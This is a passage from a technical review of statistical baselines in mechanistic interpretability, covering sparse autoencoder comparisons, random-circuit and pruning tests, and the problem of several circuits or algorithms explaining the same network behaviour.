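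They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on several measures. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Sparse probing measures how well a probe can identify a property, such as a person's profession, from one or five features. Causal editing replaces feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and tests whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still says its people speak French. The table gives average scores over three training runs for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google.

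| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But these figures do not all come from the same baseline. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing but does much worse on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on editing but does worse on probing. No baseline matches the trained SAE on all three measures. Interpretability also varies, with only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features scoring above 0.7.

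Korznikov and colleagues also tested the differences statistically, using two types of SAE, two layers of Gemma and one layer of Llama-3-8B. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of single-feature probing and 20 of 30 comparisons of causal editing. With only three runs per SAE, some of the differences that weren't significant may also be real. "Match" is therefore too strong. The results better support a claim about thresholds, because a probing cutoff of 0.65 would accept both SAEs. Guessing scores 0.50 on the probing task, and the frozen decoder, whose directions were never learned, achieves 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing.

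The soft-frozen decoder is a weaker baseline than its name suggests, because it can still learn a good deal about the real features. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a new direction at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, the single-feature probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Even that limit allows a cosine of 0.31 with a new direction. The fully frozen versions also learn, because training still adjusts whichever part is not frozen.

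Small differences on these benchmarks are hard to interpret. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each benchmark five times on a single SAE for the same layer of Gemma, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. Two single-feature probing scores had to differ by at least 0.035 to be distinguishable, and two interpretability scores by 0.016, so a gap of 0.03 could be noise in probing but probably not in interpretability. Chanin also found that on two other benchmarks, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, scores at some settings fell as SAEs trained, so no cutoff on those scores could identify a well-trained SAE.

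On some tasks, trained SAEs clearly beat random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE features to match corresponding items, such as terms in different languages. As a control, the researchers replaced the encoder with a random one that had the same number of features and the same sparsity. They decided beforehand to keep the claim in the paper's title only if the trained SAE was significantly ahead on at least 12 of 16 tasks. It was ahead in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other.

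The measure was mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. On formal mathematics, the trained SAE scored 0.10 to 0.55 higher than the random encoder. This random encoder is easier to beat than the baselines of Korznikov and colleagues, because no other part of the SAE could learn to compensate for it. But the decision rule is a good example of a threshold that researchers fixed before seeing the results.

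### Circuits that the model does not use

Pruning methods learn which components of a network to keep and which to ablate, in order to find a small circuit that performs a task. Earlier work on image models found that this kind of search can produce good performance even from a network with random weights, so the search may create the behaviour it is supposed to locate.

In 2026, a researcher tested this on language models in which most weights are zero, a design intended to make circuits easier to understand. One task was to continue sentences such as "when Rita smiled," with the right pronoun. The researcher then replaced the correct answers with "when" for female names and "is" for male ones, though neither is a plausible continuation. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% of these answers right. The original task needed about ten nodes for a similar loss.

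The nonsense task can serve as a null baseline. The real circuit's smaller size is some evidence for it, but a cutoff on accuracy alone would have accepted both circuits. The nonsense circuit probably uses the distinction between male and female names, which the model needs to choose pronouns, but the model lacks the step from a name's gender to "when" or "is".

Pruning can also find the wrong mechanism for a real behaviour. In another task, the model completed sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". The researcher ran pruning 100 times on sentences about one man and one woman, and 77 of the resulting circuits did well. A circuit can succeed on these sentences by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. On sentences about two people of the same gender, where only the first rule works, the full model gave the correct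 pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero, so they evidently used the second rule.

The ablations help explain these failures. In the full model, many components push the output in different directions. The search can remove the right combination of them to leave whatever balance the task requires. A normalisation step near the output then scales up what remains, so even a weak signal can determine the answer. When the researcher fixed this scaling at the full model's values, circuits with the same loss were much larger. They also handled the same-gender sentences better in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one.

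One proposed remedy is to ablate many different subsets of the components outside the circuit, instead of always all of them, so that the search can't rely on one convenient combination. Running the same search on copies of the network with random weights would show how much accuracy the search can produce by itself. Random subgraphs of the trained network would be a much easier baseline to beat, because they involve no search.

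### Choosing what to randomise

Researchers can destroy different parts of what a network has learned. The right choice depends on the claim, as the table shows.

| Null | What it preserves | What a higher real score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise all weights | The architecture and the input text | Training made a difference |
| Randomise everything except the embeddings | The learned embeddings as well | Training the later layers made a difference |
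| Re-initialise one block of layers | The rest of the trained network | Training that block made a difference |
| Rotate the activations at random | All the information, along with distances and angles | Individual neurons are special |
| Shuffle the labels | The trained network and its activations | The activations are related to the label |

Rotation is useless as a null for an ordinary linear probe. If a probe with weights *w* reads a property from activations *h*, and *R* is the rotation, then

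(*Rw*) · (*Rh*) = *w* · *h*

so a probe with rotated weights gives exactly the same answers. For claims about single neurons, however, rotation is a demanding test. When Bau and colleagues replaced neurons with random mixtures of this kind, 80% of the concepts with a detector disappeared.

Re-initialising one block of a transformer can leave information from earlier layers largely intact, because each layer adds its result to the activations it receives. This baseline is therefore suitable for measuring what the block adds to a probe's accuracy. It is less suitable for testing claims about the model's behaviour, because later layers receive unfamiliar activations and may fail for reasons unrelated to the concept.

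"Random weights" can also mean several things. Heap and colleagues found that randomized copies of Pythia with the same weight mean and variance as the trained model resembled it more closely than Pythia did before training. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), which tests saliency maps, "full randomization" leaves the normalisation layers and parts of the attention mechanism at their trained values. A researcher who reports a p-value should say which weights were random and how they were drawn.

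None of these nulls distinguishes learning the concept from learning in general. A trained network may beat random ones because training gave its activations a more convenient scale, or made it better at processing text of any kind. A stricter null is a network trained on data where knowing the concept doesn't help with the task. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a version for saliency maps, in which researchers train the network on shuffled labels and check that the maps change. Ravichander and colleagues similarly trained a network only on past-tense sentences and then probed it for tense. This null requires training new networks, whereas randomising weights takes almost no effort.

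### Input structure survives random weights

Randomising a network's weights removes what it has learned but preserves much of the structure of its input. *Playing the network backward* cites this problem for saliency maps, which can stay similar after randomisation because the image's edges and textures still affect them. Whether this problem matters depends on the claim being tested.

Requiring a trained model to beat random networks can be too strict a test of whether information is readable. For example, if a word's part of speech can be read equally well from BERT's first layer and from a random network, the test would reject the true claim that it can be read from BERT. Shuffled labels are a better baseline for that claim. Random networks are the right comparison for the narrower claim that training made the information easier to read. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accordingly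 treats the trained model's gain over random networks as the quantity of interest.

The test can be too lenient when the claim is that a network uses the information. The tense experiment by Ravichander and colleagues shows that a network can carry information its task does not require, and training could make such information easier to decode. A probe on the trained network could then score higher than probes on every random network, even if the later layers don't use the information it decodes.

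Measuring an ablation effect instead of probe accuracy does not solve this. On the Mary and John task, a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights should have an average logit difference close to zero, so ablating 26 of its heads would change that average very little. Many arbitrary sets of 26 heads in the trained model would have a larger effect and reach the smallest possible p-value. To show that particular heads matter, the null has to keep the trained model's behaviour and vary only which components the researcher selects.

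## Random circuits as a baseline

Random circuits keep the trained network's weights and vary only which connections are included. If random circuits do about as well as the candidate, the candidate's score is not evidence that its particular connections matter.

Shi and colleagues built five statistical tests for circuits. Three test for an ideal that few real circuits could meet, and two rank the candidate among random circuits. They applied the tests to six published circuits. Two come from tiny networks whose weights a compiler produced from a program, so researchers know the correct circuit. One of these networks reverses a list, and the other computes the proportion of x's in a string. The other four circuits come from trained networks: the Mary and John and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small, the Docstring circuit in a four-layer model, and an induction circuit in a two-layer model.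 An induction circuit continues text that has appeared before, so if "Dursley" appeared earlier, it completes "Durs" with "ley".

### Three tests of an ideal circuit

If a circuit reproduces the full model, each should outscore the other about half the time. The null hypothesis of the equivalence test is that the circuit outscores the model on 40% to 60% of prompts:

|P(*s*(*C*) > *s*(*M*)) − 0.5| < 0.1

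Here *M* is the model, *C* is the circuit, and *s* is the score on one prompt, such as the logit difference. The circuit passes if the data do not reject this hypothesis. The Mary and John circuit outscored the model on 24% of prompts, Docstring on 10%, Greater-Than on 7% and induction on 3%, so all four failed. The test ignores the size of the gap, so a circuit that always scored 0.01 below the model would fail, while one that scored 5 above it on half the prompts and 5 below it on the rest would pass.

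The independence test concerns what remains after knocking out the circuit. If the circuit does all the work, the rest of the network should do no better on prompts where the full model does well. The null hypothesis is therefore that the two scores are statistically independent:

*s*(everything outside *C*) ⫫ *s*(*M*)

Shi and colleagues measure the dependence between the scores, then repeatedly shuffle one set of scores among the prompts to see how much dependence arises by chance. The circuit again passes if the test does not reject the null hypothesis. The induction circuit passed (p = 0.67), but the Mary and John (p = 0.01), Docstring (p = 0.01) and Greater-Than (p < 0.001) circuits failed. A circuit can fail without missing an important part, since anything that makes a prompt harder for the whole network could affect both scores.

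The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges. Removing an edge *e* from the circuit changes the score by some average amount, δ(*e*). To decide how large this has to be, Shi and colleagues need the same measurement for edges that do nothing. They get it from "inflated" circuits. They add a random path from the input to the output, which brings in at least one new edge, then remove one of the new edges and record the change. The null hypothesis for each edge is that removing it matters more than removing at least 90% of these added edges:

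P(δ(*e*) > δ(added edge)) > 0.9

Suppose removing an edge changes the logit difference by 0.02. If 9,500 of 10,000 added edges have a smaller effect, the edge counts as necessary. If only 6,000 do, the test rejects the null hypothesis that the edge is necessary. A circuit passes if, after a Bonferroni correction, the test doesn't reject this hypothesis for any of its edges. Only the induction circuit and the two compiled circuits clearly passed.

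This improves on a cutoff like the 1% that Wang and colleagues used to check their circuit for superfluous heads, because the cutoff now comes from edges that presumably do nothing. But the correction guards against calling a necessary edge unnecessary, not against keeping a useless edge in the circuit. With 10,000 added edges and a circuit of 1,041 edges, as in the version of the Mary and John circuit that Conmy and colleagues used, the corrected test calls an edge unnecessary if it beats fewer than about 88.8% of the added ones. A useless edge would therefore survive about 11% of the time, so if the circuit contained 200 useless edges, the test would miss about 22 of them.

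The paper contradicts itself about Docstring. The main text says the circuit passes the minimality test, but an appendix says it fails and that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from the added ones. The main text also says some of the circuit's edges can be removed without affecting faithfulness, and attributes this to the added edges having effects close to zero. When the added edges have almost no effect, a circuit edge with very little effect can still have a larger one than 90% of them.

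In all three tests, a circuit passes if the null hypothesis is not rejected, so it can pass easily when there is too little data. (The caption of the paper's results table says the reverse, but the ticks in the table make sense only as passes.) With ten prompts, the equivalence test rejects the null hypothesis only if the circuit outscores the model on at most one prompt or at least nine. A circuit that outscores the model 20% of the time would pass in 62% of such experiments. With 100 prompts, it would almost always fail. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. The induction circuit was the only circuit from a trained network to pass the independence test, and its dataset had just 40 text sequences.

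### Ranking a circuit among random ones

In the sufficiency test, the circuit has to earn its pass. Let *D*(*C*) be the average squared difference between the circuit's score and the model's, so a lower value means a more faithful circuit, and let *R* be a random circuit. In the version that Shi and colleagues ran, the null hypothesis is that the candidate is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits:

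P(*D*(*C*) < *D*(*R*)) < 0.9

Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits for each comparison. The candidate passes if the test rejects, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that it is better than no more than 90% of all random circuits. A candidate better than exactly 90% would beat at least 95 of the 100 about 5.8% of the time and at least 96 about 2.4% of the time, so a candidate must beat at least 96 to pass.

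Whether a candidate circuit can pass depends partly on how many random circuits it is compared with. With 28 or fewer, even a candidate that beats them all would fail, because a candidate better than only 90% of all possible random circuits would also beat them all more than 5% of the time. With 100, a candidate better than 95% of all possible random circuits passes only 44% of the time, and one better than 98% passes 95% of the time.

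At the 5% level, the sufficiency test and the formula for random sets of neurons, p = (1 + *b*)/(1 + *n*), both happen to require beating 96 out of 100 random draws. With 1,000 draws, the sufficiency test requires about 916 wins and the formula requires 951. They differ because the formula tests whether the candidate could itself be a random draw, while the sufficiency test checks whether it is in the top 10%. Drawing more circuits makes the sufficiency test more precise but leaves its cutoff at the top 10%.

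The partial necessity test compares the damage from knocking out the candidate with the damage from knocking out a random circuit. Its null hypothesis is

P(knocking out *C* does more damage than knocking out *R*) ≤ 0.9

where damage is the same squared difference from the intact model's score. The candidate passes if the test rejects this. Shi and colleagues tried two sources of random circuits, one that excluded the candidate's own edges and one that used the whole model.

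| Test | Compiled (both) | Induction | Mary and John | Greater-Than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Sufficiency: size of random circuits beaten, as a share of the model | – | 30% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Partial necessity, random circuits from outside the candidate | – | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
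| Partial necessity, random circuits from the whole model | – | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The Mary and John circuit, with about 3% of the model's edges, is more faithful than random circuits with 90% of them. This is a weaker test than it sounds, because a random circuit that keeps 90% of the edges leaves out about 104 of the candidate's 1,041, and any of these could be important. If it kept each edge independently with 90% probability, the chance of keeping all 1,041 would be about 1 in 10⁴⁸.

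Shi and colleagues make better use of this fact. If a candidate circuit is the whole mechanism, a random circuit should match it only when the random circuit contains the candidate. They therefore compare how often random circuits of different sizes match the candidate with how often they contain it. The two curves had similar shapes overall. They agreed more closely for the induction circuit than for the Docstring circuit, although both circuits had done equally well in the sufficiency test.

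A circuit can score better than nearly any random circuit even if many of its edges are unnecessary. Shi and colleagues removed edges from the published circuits, starting with those that mattered least. They could remove about 50% of the Greater-Than circuit and 20% of the Mary and John circuit (about 200 of 1,041 edges) with little loss of faithfulness.

Oddly, for both GPT-2 small circuits, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone when the replacement activations came from another prompt, but not when they were zeros. This is probably because a model with every activation replaced produces the output it would give for the other prompt. In the Mary and John task, that prompt contains neither name, so the logit difference should be near zero. If the intact model's logit difference is 3.5, the squared difference between the two models is 12.25. Knocking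 out only the circuit leaves the rest of the network with a mixture of signals from two prompts. If the output then favours "John" by 0.5, the squared difference is 16. Shi and colleagues conclude that a knockout effect is not enough to judge a circuit by.

They also warn that the tests are open to p-hacking, and that people may put too much confidence in circuits that pass. A researcher can choose the size of the random circuits, the source of their edges and the 90% threshold, so the result is much stronger evidence if the researcher fixed these in advance.

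### What a random circuit should match

A random circuit is usually the same size as the candidate, but size can mean the number of edges or the number of components. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, shows that this choice can make the comparison misleading. Mahale found thousands of circuits for the Mary and John task by varying the search settings, and gave each a short description of which part of the network it was mostly in and how widely it was spread. Pairs of these circuits had different descriptions 73% of the time, compared with 68% for random circuits with the same numbers of edges. The discovered circuits therefore appeared less consistent than random ones.

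The comparison was unfair because a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 of GPT-2 small's main components (its attention heads and MLP layers), so all such circuits get the same description. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the descriptions differed 27% of the time for discovered circuits and 42% for random ones. Pooling circuits of different sizes can reverse this result and make random circuits look more consistent than discovered ones.

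Random circuits should also contain complete paths from the input to the output, which most small random sets of edges lack. ACDC's circuit for Greater-Than has 68 edges, and more than 99% of random draws of 68 edges from GPT-2 small's 32,491 contain no complete path. A circuit without a complete path behaves like an empty one, so any candidate with a single useful connection would beat nearly all of these draws. With 1,000 edges, the average draw contains more than 300 complete paths, so drawing edges at random gives a much harder baseline for large circuits than for small ones.

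Shi and colleagues avoid empty circuits by building each random circuit from random walks that run from input to output, adding walks until the circuit is large enough. But random walks may favour late layers. If each step is equally likely to lead to any later component, a walk is more than ten times as likely to pass through a given attention head in GPT-2 small's last layer as through one in its first, because many walks skip the early layers. This would make the baseline stricter for candidates whose important edges are late in the network than for those whose important edges are early.

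Matching the layers directly avoids this imbalance. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, looked for attention heads that influence how Pythia-410M weighs evidence. They selected eight heads using strings of repeated letters, then tested them on a task in ordinary English, where the model reads sixteen reports and judges whether more of them say that an item is open or closed. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, while ablating random heads, with the same number taken from each layer, lowered it by 0.8 points. Because they selected the heads on different prompts, the result also avoids the usual advantage of selecting and testing on the same data.

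Another of their experiments shows that a fixed cutoff and a random baseline can lead to different conclusions. They looked for a set of heads whose ablation removed at least 85% of the effect of changing the letter counts. For one ordering of the letters, ablating the best set they found, which had 12 heads, removed only 65.5%, so it missed the cutoff. Ablating random sets from the same layers removed 4.3%. The 12 heads are clearly important, but the model has other ways to produce much of the effect.

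A random circuit that contains the whole candidate may be just as faithful, but that isn't evidence against the candidate. If 8% of the random circuits contain it, even a perfect candidate might beat only 92% of them and fail the sufficiency test. Shi and colleagues therefore suggest lowering the required share to account for this overlap, here to 92% at most.

Overlap also affects knockout tests. Removing a random circuit that shares important edges with the candidate removes part of the mechanism, so the candidate's effect stands out less. The Docstring circuit passed when the random circuits excluded its edges and failed when they could include them. Passing with those edges excluded supports only the claim that the candidate's edges matter more than the others. A uniform draw of 1,041 edges from GPT-2 small would share only about 33 with the Mary and John circuit, so excluding the candidate's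 edges probably matters less there than in a four-layer model.

A random baseline is most informative when the candidate circuit fails to beat it. *ApproxBrain* (2026) searches for small circuits in simulated nervous systems built from maps of real neural wiring. In one model, the search did no better than removing neurons at random, because the interface alone reproduced most of the response and even a nearly empty circuit was sufficient. A high sufficiency score in that model would not have been evidence that the search had found a meaningful circuit. In another model, which simulates walking, the search confirmed that a published circuit of 148 neurons was sufficient, and none of the subsets it tried with one or two fewer neurons was.

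At the other extreme, several candidate circuits for the same task might all beat every random circuit. The search would then be unlikely to have returned arbitrary edges, but the comparison would not show which candidate is the best explanation.

### Stricter baselines of the same size

The source of the random edges should depend on what the researcher wants to credit. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a program that removes edges from GPT-2 small until a small, faithful circuit remains. Khadka tested it on seven behaviours it had not seen in training and ran three checks on each circuit.

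The first check counted how many components from published circuits each new circuit recovered. For the six behaviours with a published list, the new circuits recovered most or all of the components, such as 11 of 12 for subject–verb agreement. The other two checks used a faithfulness score that is 1 for the full model and 0 for an empty circuit. Knocking out the circuit left a score between −0.05 and 0.04, and replacing it with a random subgraph of the same size gave 0.00 for all seven behaviours.

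The last result is weaker than it looks because the program could choose only from the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranked highest. Khadka notes that any sufficiently large subgraph of those 3,000 edges is faithful enough to meet the target, but does not report which edges the random subgraphs were drawn from or how many subgraphs there were. If they were drawn from all 32,000 edges, much of the circuit's advantage may be due to EAP-IG rather than the program. The program also gets several attempts at each behaviour and keeps the most faithful circuit, so a fair random baseline would get as many attempts.

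Another comparison in the same study isolates the program's contribution better. Khadka took the same number of edges as the program had kept, choosing those with the highest EAP-IG scores, and measured their faithfulness. The program's circuit was at least as faithful on nine of ten behaviours, three of which it had trained on. Between 30% and 50% of its edges were not among the highest-scoring ones, and deleting those edges lowered faithfulness on nine of the ten. Top-ranked edges are a much harder baseline than random ones, and beating them supports the more specific claim that the program finds useful edges that attribution scores miss.

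CircuitKIT, a software library, includes random circuits and a second baseline that keeps the components with the largest weights. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, report two statistics:

ratio = circuit's score / average baseline score

*z* = (circuit's score − average random score) / standard deviation of the random scores

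They ran EAP-IG on six language models and two tasks. On the Mary and John task, the circuit scored between 1.2 and 7.2 times as high as random circuits of the same size in five of the models. The random circuits scored zero or less in the sixth model on that task and in all six models on Greater-Than. The ratio is meaningless in those cases, so the library prints a symbol instead.

Seth and colleagues call these seven cases the strongest separation, but an undefined ratio does not imply a large gap. If a circuit scores 0.1 and the random circuits average −0.01, the ratio is undefined although the gap is only 0.11. If the scores are 3 and 1, the ratio is 3 and the gap is 2. The *z*-score and the candidate's rank among the random circuits avoid this problem, though the *z*-score can mislead if a few random circuits have extreme scores.

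The lowest ratio, 1.2, came from Gemma-2-2B. Its circuit had a perfect score of 1.00 in a patching test of faithfulness, yet random circuits averaged 83% of its task score. One reason may be that the circuits were large, since the search discarded only 30% of the components. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, the circuit had 371 of 528 components, and a random set of the same size would share about 261 of them. Because random circuits this large already contain most of the candidate circuit, comparing it with them is more informative about the components left out than about those kept.

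The comparison also has the weaknesses of the score it uses, so a circuit that beats the baselines under one kind of ablation may not work under another. On a custom task about refusing harmful requests, the circuit for a small Qwen model scored 1.71 times as high as random circuits and 1.44 times as high as the large-weight baseline. But when Seth and colleagues instead set everything outside the circuit to zero, the model leaned towards complying with the harmful requests.

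Seth and colleagues also used matched random selections to test whether circuits are useful. They removed 30% of the attention heads and MLP layers from a Llama model and measured how much of its accuracy on yes-or-no questions it kept:

| Components removed | Accuracy kept | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11 |
| Lowest-ranked by IBCircuit | 98.6% | 156 |
| Lowest-ranked by EAP-IG | 57.1% | 35.5 |
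| Random | 51.9% | 340,000 |

IBCircuit learns which components to keep by gradient descent. EAP-IG's ranking was barely better than random on the task itself but far better on ordinary text, so whether a selection beats chance can depend on the outcome measured. The comparison used a single seed, so the small difference in accuracy could easily be noise.

In another experiment, fine-tuning a random 30% of components worked as well as fine-tuning the 30% that a circuit method ranked highest. Across 16 combinations of model and method, the average difference in accuracy was −0.1 percentage points. Fine-tuning the top-ranked components raised accuracy from 41% to as much as 70%. Without the random baseline, that gain would look like evidence that the circuit identifies the right parameters to train.

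### A null threshold for every edge

Ranking a whole circuit against random ones does not show which of its edges belong in it. *Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes controlling errors at the level of edges. It combines one threshold applied to every edge in the network with a second threshold derived from a null hypothesis. The second threshold is meant to limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of including at least one edge that does not belong.

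Papernotes, a website that summarises research papers, describes how the first threshold works. The researcher chooses how much of the model's behaviour the circuit must retain, such as 95%. The method ranks all the edges by attribution score and looks for the highest cutoff that meets the target. Each step tests a cutoff and halves the remaining range, so 15 tests are enough for GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. On the Mary and John task, this produced a circuit of about 750 edges. The table shows how much the model's loss rose when it had only the circuit, and when it had everything except the circuit:

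| Edges in the circuit | Loss added, circuit alone | Loss added, circuit removed |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2.72 | 5.84 |
| 750 | 0.76 | 8.43 |
| 1,500 | 1.14 | 8.07 |

The circuit of 750 edges did best on both measures. But a search that halves the range at each step is reliable only if adding edges never makes a circuit worse, and the circuit of 1,500 edges was worse than the one of 750. The search could therefore miss a smaller circuit that also meets the target. Whether a circuit meets the target also depends on the measure of behaviour. When the loss rises by 0.76, the probability of the right name typically falls by about half, which few people would describe as retaining 95% of the behaviour.

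A retention target also does not limit false positives. The search adds edges until the circuit performs well enough, whether or not each edge's score is distinguishable from noise. Controlling the family-wise error rate would address this, but Papernotes gives no measured error rates. This control can also conflict with the retention target. Suppose a circuit needs every edge that scores above 0.010 to retain 95% of the behaviour, but irrelevant edges often score as high as 0.015. A cutoff of 0.010 would admit irrelevant edges, while a cutoff above 0.015 would leave the circuit short of its target.

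The method also includes some edges just below the cutoff, so that small changes in the data do not alter the circuit much. With a cutoff of 0.010 and a margin of 20%, it can include edges that score as low as 0.008, and any error guarantee would have to apply to that lower value. Papernotes reports that varying the retention target from 90% to 99% changed the circuit's benchmark score by only 0.012. This shows that the score is not sensitive to the target, but not how many of the selected edges are false positives. Running the same search on prompts with shuffled answers would directly estimate how many edges it selects when there is no behaviour to explain.

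## Why several incompatible explanations can pass the same threshold

A candidate circuit that beats every random circuit may not be the only one that does. To conclude that a set of components is the network's representation of a concept, a researcher needs an argument like this:

1. The set clears a calibrated threshold.
2. Its score is therefore not due to chance.
3. The network therefore uses the set for the concept.
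4. Nothing incompatible with the set clears the same threshold.
5. The set is therefore the network's representation of the concept.

Step 2 follows only for the kind of chance that the null baseline captures. For example, a probe can beat one trained on shuffled labels and still do no better than one trained on a network with random weights. Step 3 needs an intervention, because a network can carry information that it never uses. Step 4 is a separate premise about all the other candidates, so no score for this candidate can establish it.

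Researchers rarely state step 4, but they often write as if it were true. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) lists papers that set out to find "the circuit" for a task, including Wang and colleagues' paper on the Mary and John task.

### Two paths that each suffice

A question about a network is identifiable if the possible evidence singles out one answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this precise. The researcher chooses a set of admissible explanations, such as all subgraphs of the network, and a set of questions, such as what the network outputs on each prompt or after each ablation. The error of an explanation *e* is then

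*L*(*e*) = average over questions of the distance between the network's answer and *e*'s answer

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest error, ignoring differences the researcher declared unimportant in advance. This is the error with unlimited data, so more prompts of the same kind can't separate two explanations that tie.

The paper's example is a network whose input *X* is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit is any subset of the two units, with the units outside it set to zero. The table shows when each circuit gives the same output as the full network.

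| Circuit | Ordinary inputs | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Always right | Always right | Wrong when *X* = 0 |
| B only | Always right | Wrong when *X* = 0 | Always right |
| A and B | Always right | Always right | Always right |
| Neither | Wrong when *X* = 1 | Always wrong | Always wrong |

Three circuits are perfectly faithful on ordinary inputs, so even a cutoff of 100% would accept all three. Two of them, A and B, tie for smallest, so choosing by size doesn't leave a single circuit. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats them alike can choose between them.

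Forcing each unit to 1 rules out every explanation except the circuit with both units. A necessity test would also do this here, because ablating either unit alone has no effect. Adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations. But the researcher in this example knew which units to force. In a large network, some redundant paths may be active only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would separate them.

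### Swapping values between runs

Forcing A to 1 is a simple case of an interchange intervention, which tests whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. Suppose the algorithm for the Mary and John task stores whether the first or the second name is the recipient. The stored value is "first" for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and "second" for "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". Copying the value "second" into the run on the Mary and John sentence should change the algorithm's answer from "Mary" to "John".

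The researcher makes the same swap in the network, by copying the activations of the candidate neurons from the Anna and Tom run into the Mary and John run. If the network now answers "John", it agrees with the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of prompt pairs on which they agree:

IIA = (pairs with the same output after the swap) / (all pairs)

An interchange intervention is a more demanding test than an ablation, because the algorithm has to predict the specific new answer and not just that performance will drop. But perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for one algorithm doesn't rule out perfect IIA for another.

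### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The team searched for explanations in two ways.

In the circuit-first search, they ran every subgraph as a separate network and kept the 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

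The algorithm-first search started with two logical formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold the formulas' intermediate values. It found 159 assignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each formula.

Some of the interpretations differ only in the cutoff the researcher chooses between "off" and "on". In a second XOR network, with a cutoff of 0.777, one neuron in the second hidden layer counts as active unless both inputs are 1, which is an intermediate step in computing XOR. With a cutoff of 0.987, the same neuron counts as active only when exactly one input is 1, which is already the network's final answer.

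The totals overstate how many substantially different explanations there are. For that same neuron, the list includes both "OR" and "copy the first value", which differ only for a combination of values that never occurs in normal operation. The four formulas that fit the second network form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair describe the same neurons with 0 and 1 swapped. The circuit count also probably includes many circuits that differ only by a superfluous connection. But some of the explanations do conflict. Two neurons in the first hidden layer could each be treated as holding "at least one input is 1" with a perfect IIA, so the test did not determine where the network stores that value.

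The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first figures are undercounts because Méloux and colleagues tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid assignment of an algorithm to neurons, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

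A stricter cutoff can't separate these explanations, since they all have perfect scores. It is less clear how far the result extends to language models. The largest network in the study distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

### Different circuits, similar behaviour

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can check whether different circuits for one task behave differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* runs this check on a copying task. The prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model should answer with the target.

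The researchers divided the vocabulary into four bands by word frequency in the training data. They ran ACDC three times on each band and three times on a mixture of all four. They repeated this on five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

All 75 circuits look good by the usual standards. Each was more accurate than 100 random circuits of the same size, although the random circuits did not have to contain complete paths. Removing a circuit's edges reduced the model's accuracy to at most 0.44%. Yet in the largest model, circuits for different bands had an average Jaccard index of only 0.37. A researcher who compared a circuit for rare words with one for common words could easily conclude that the model copies the two kinds of word by different mechanisms.

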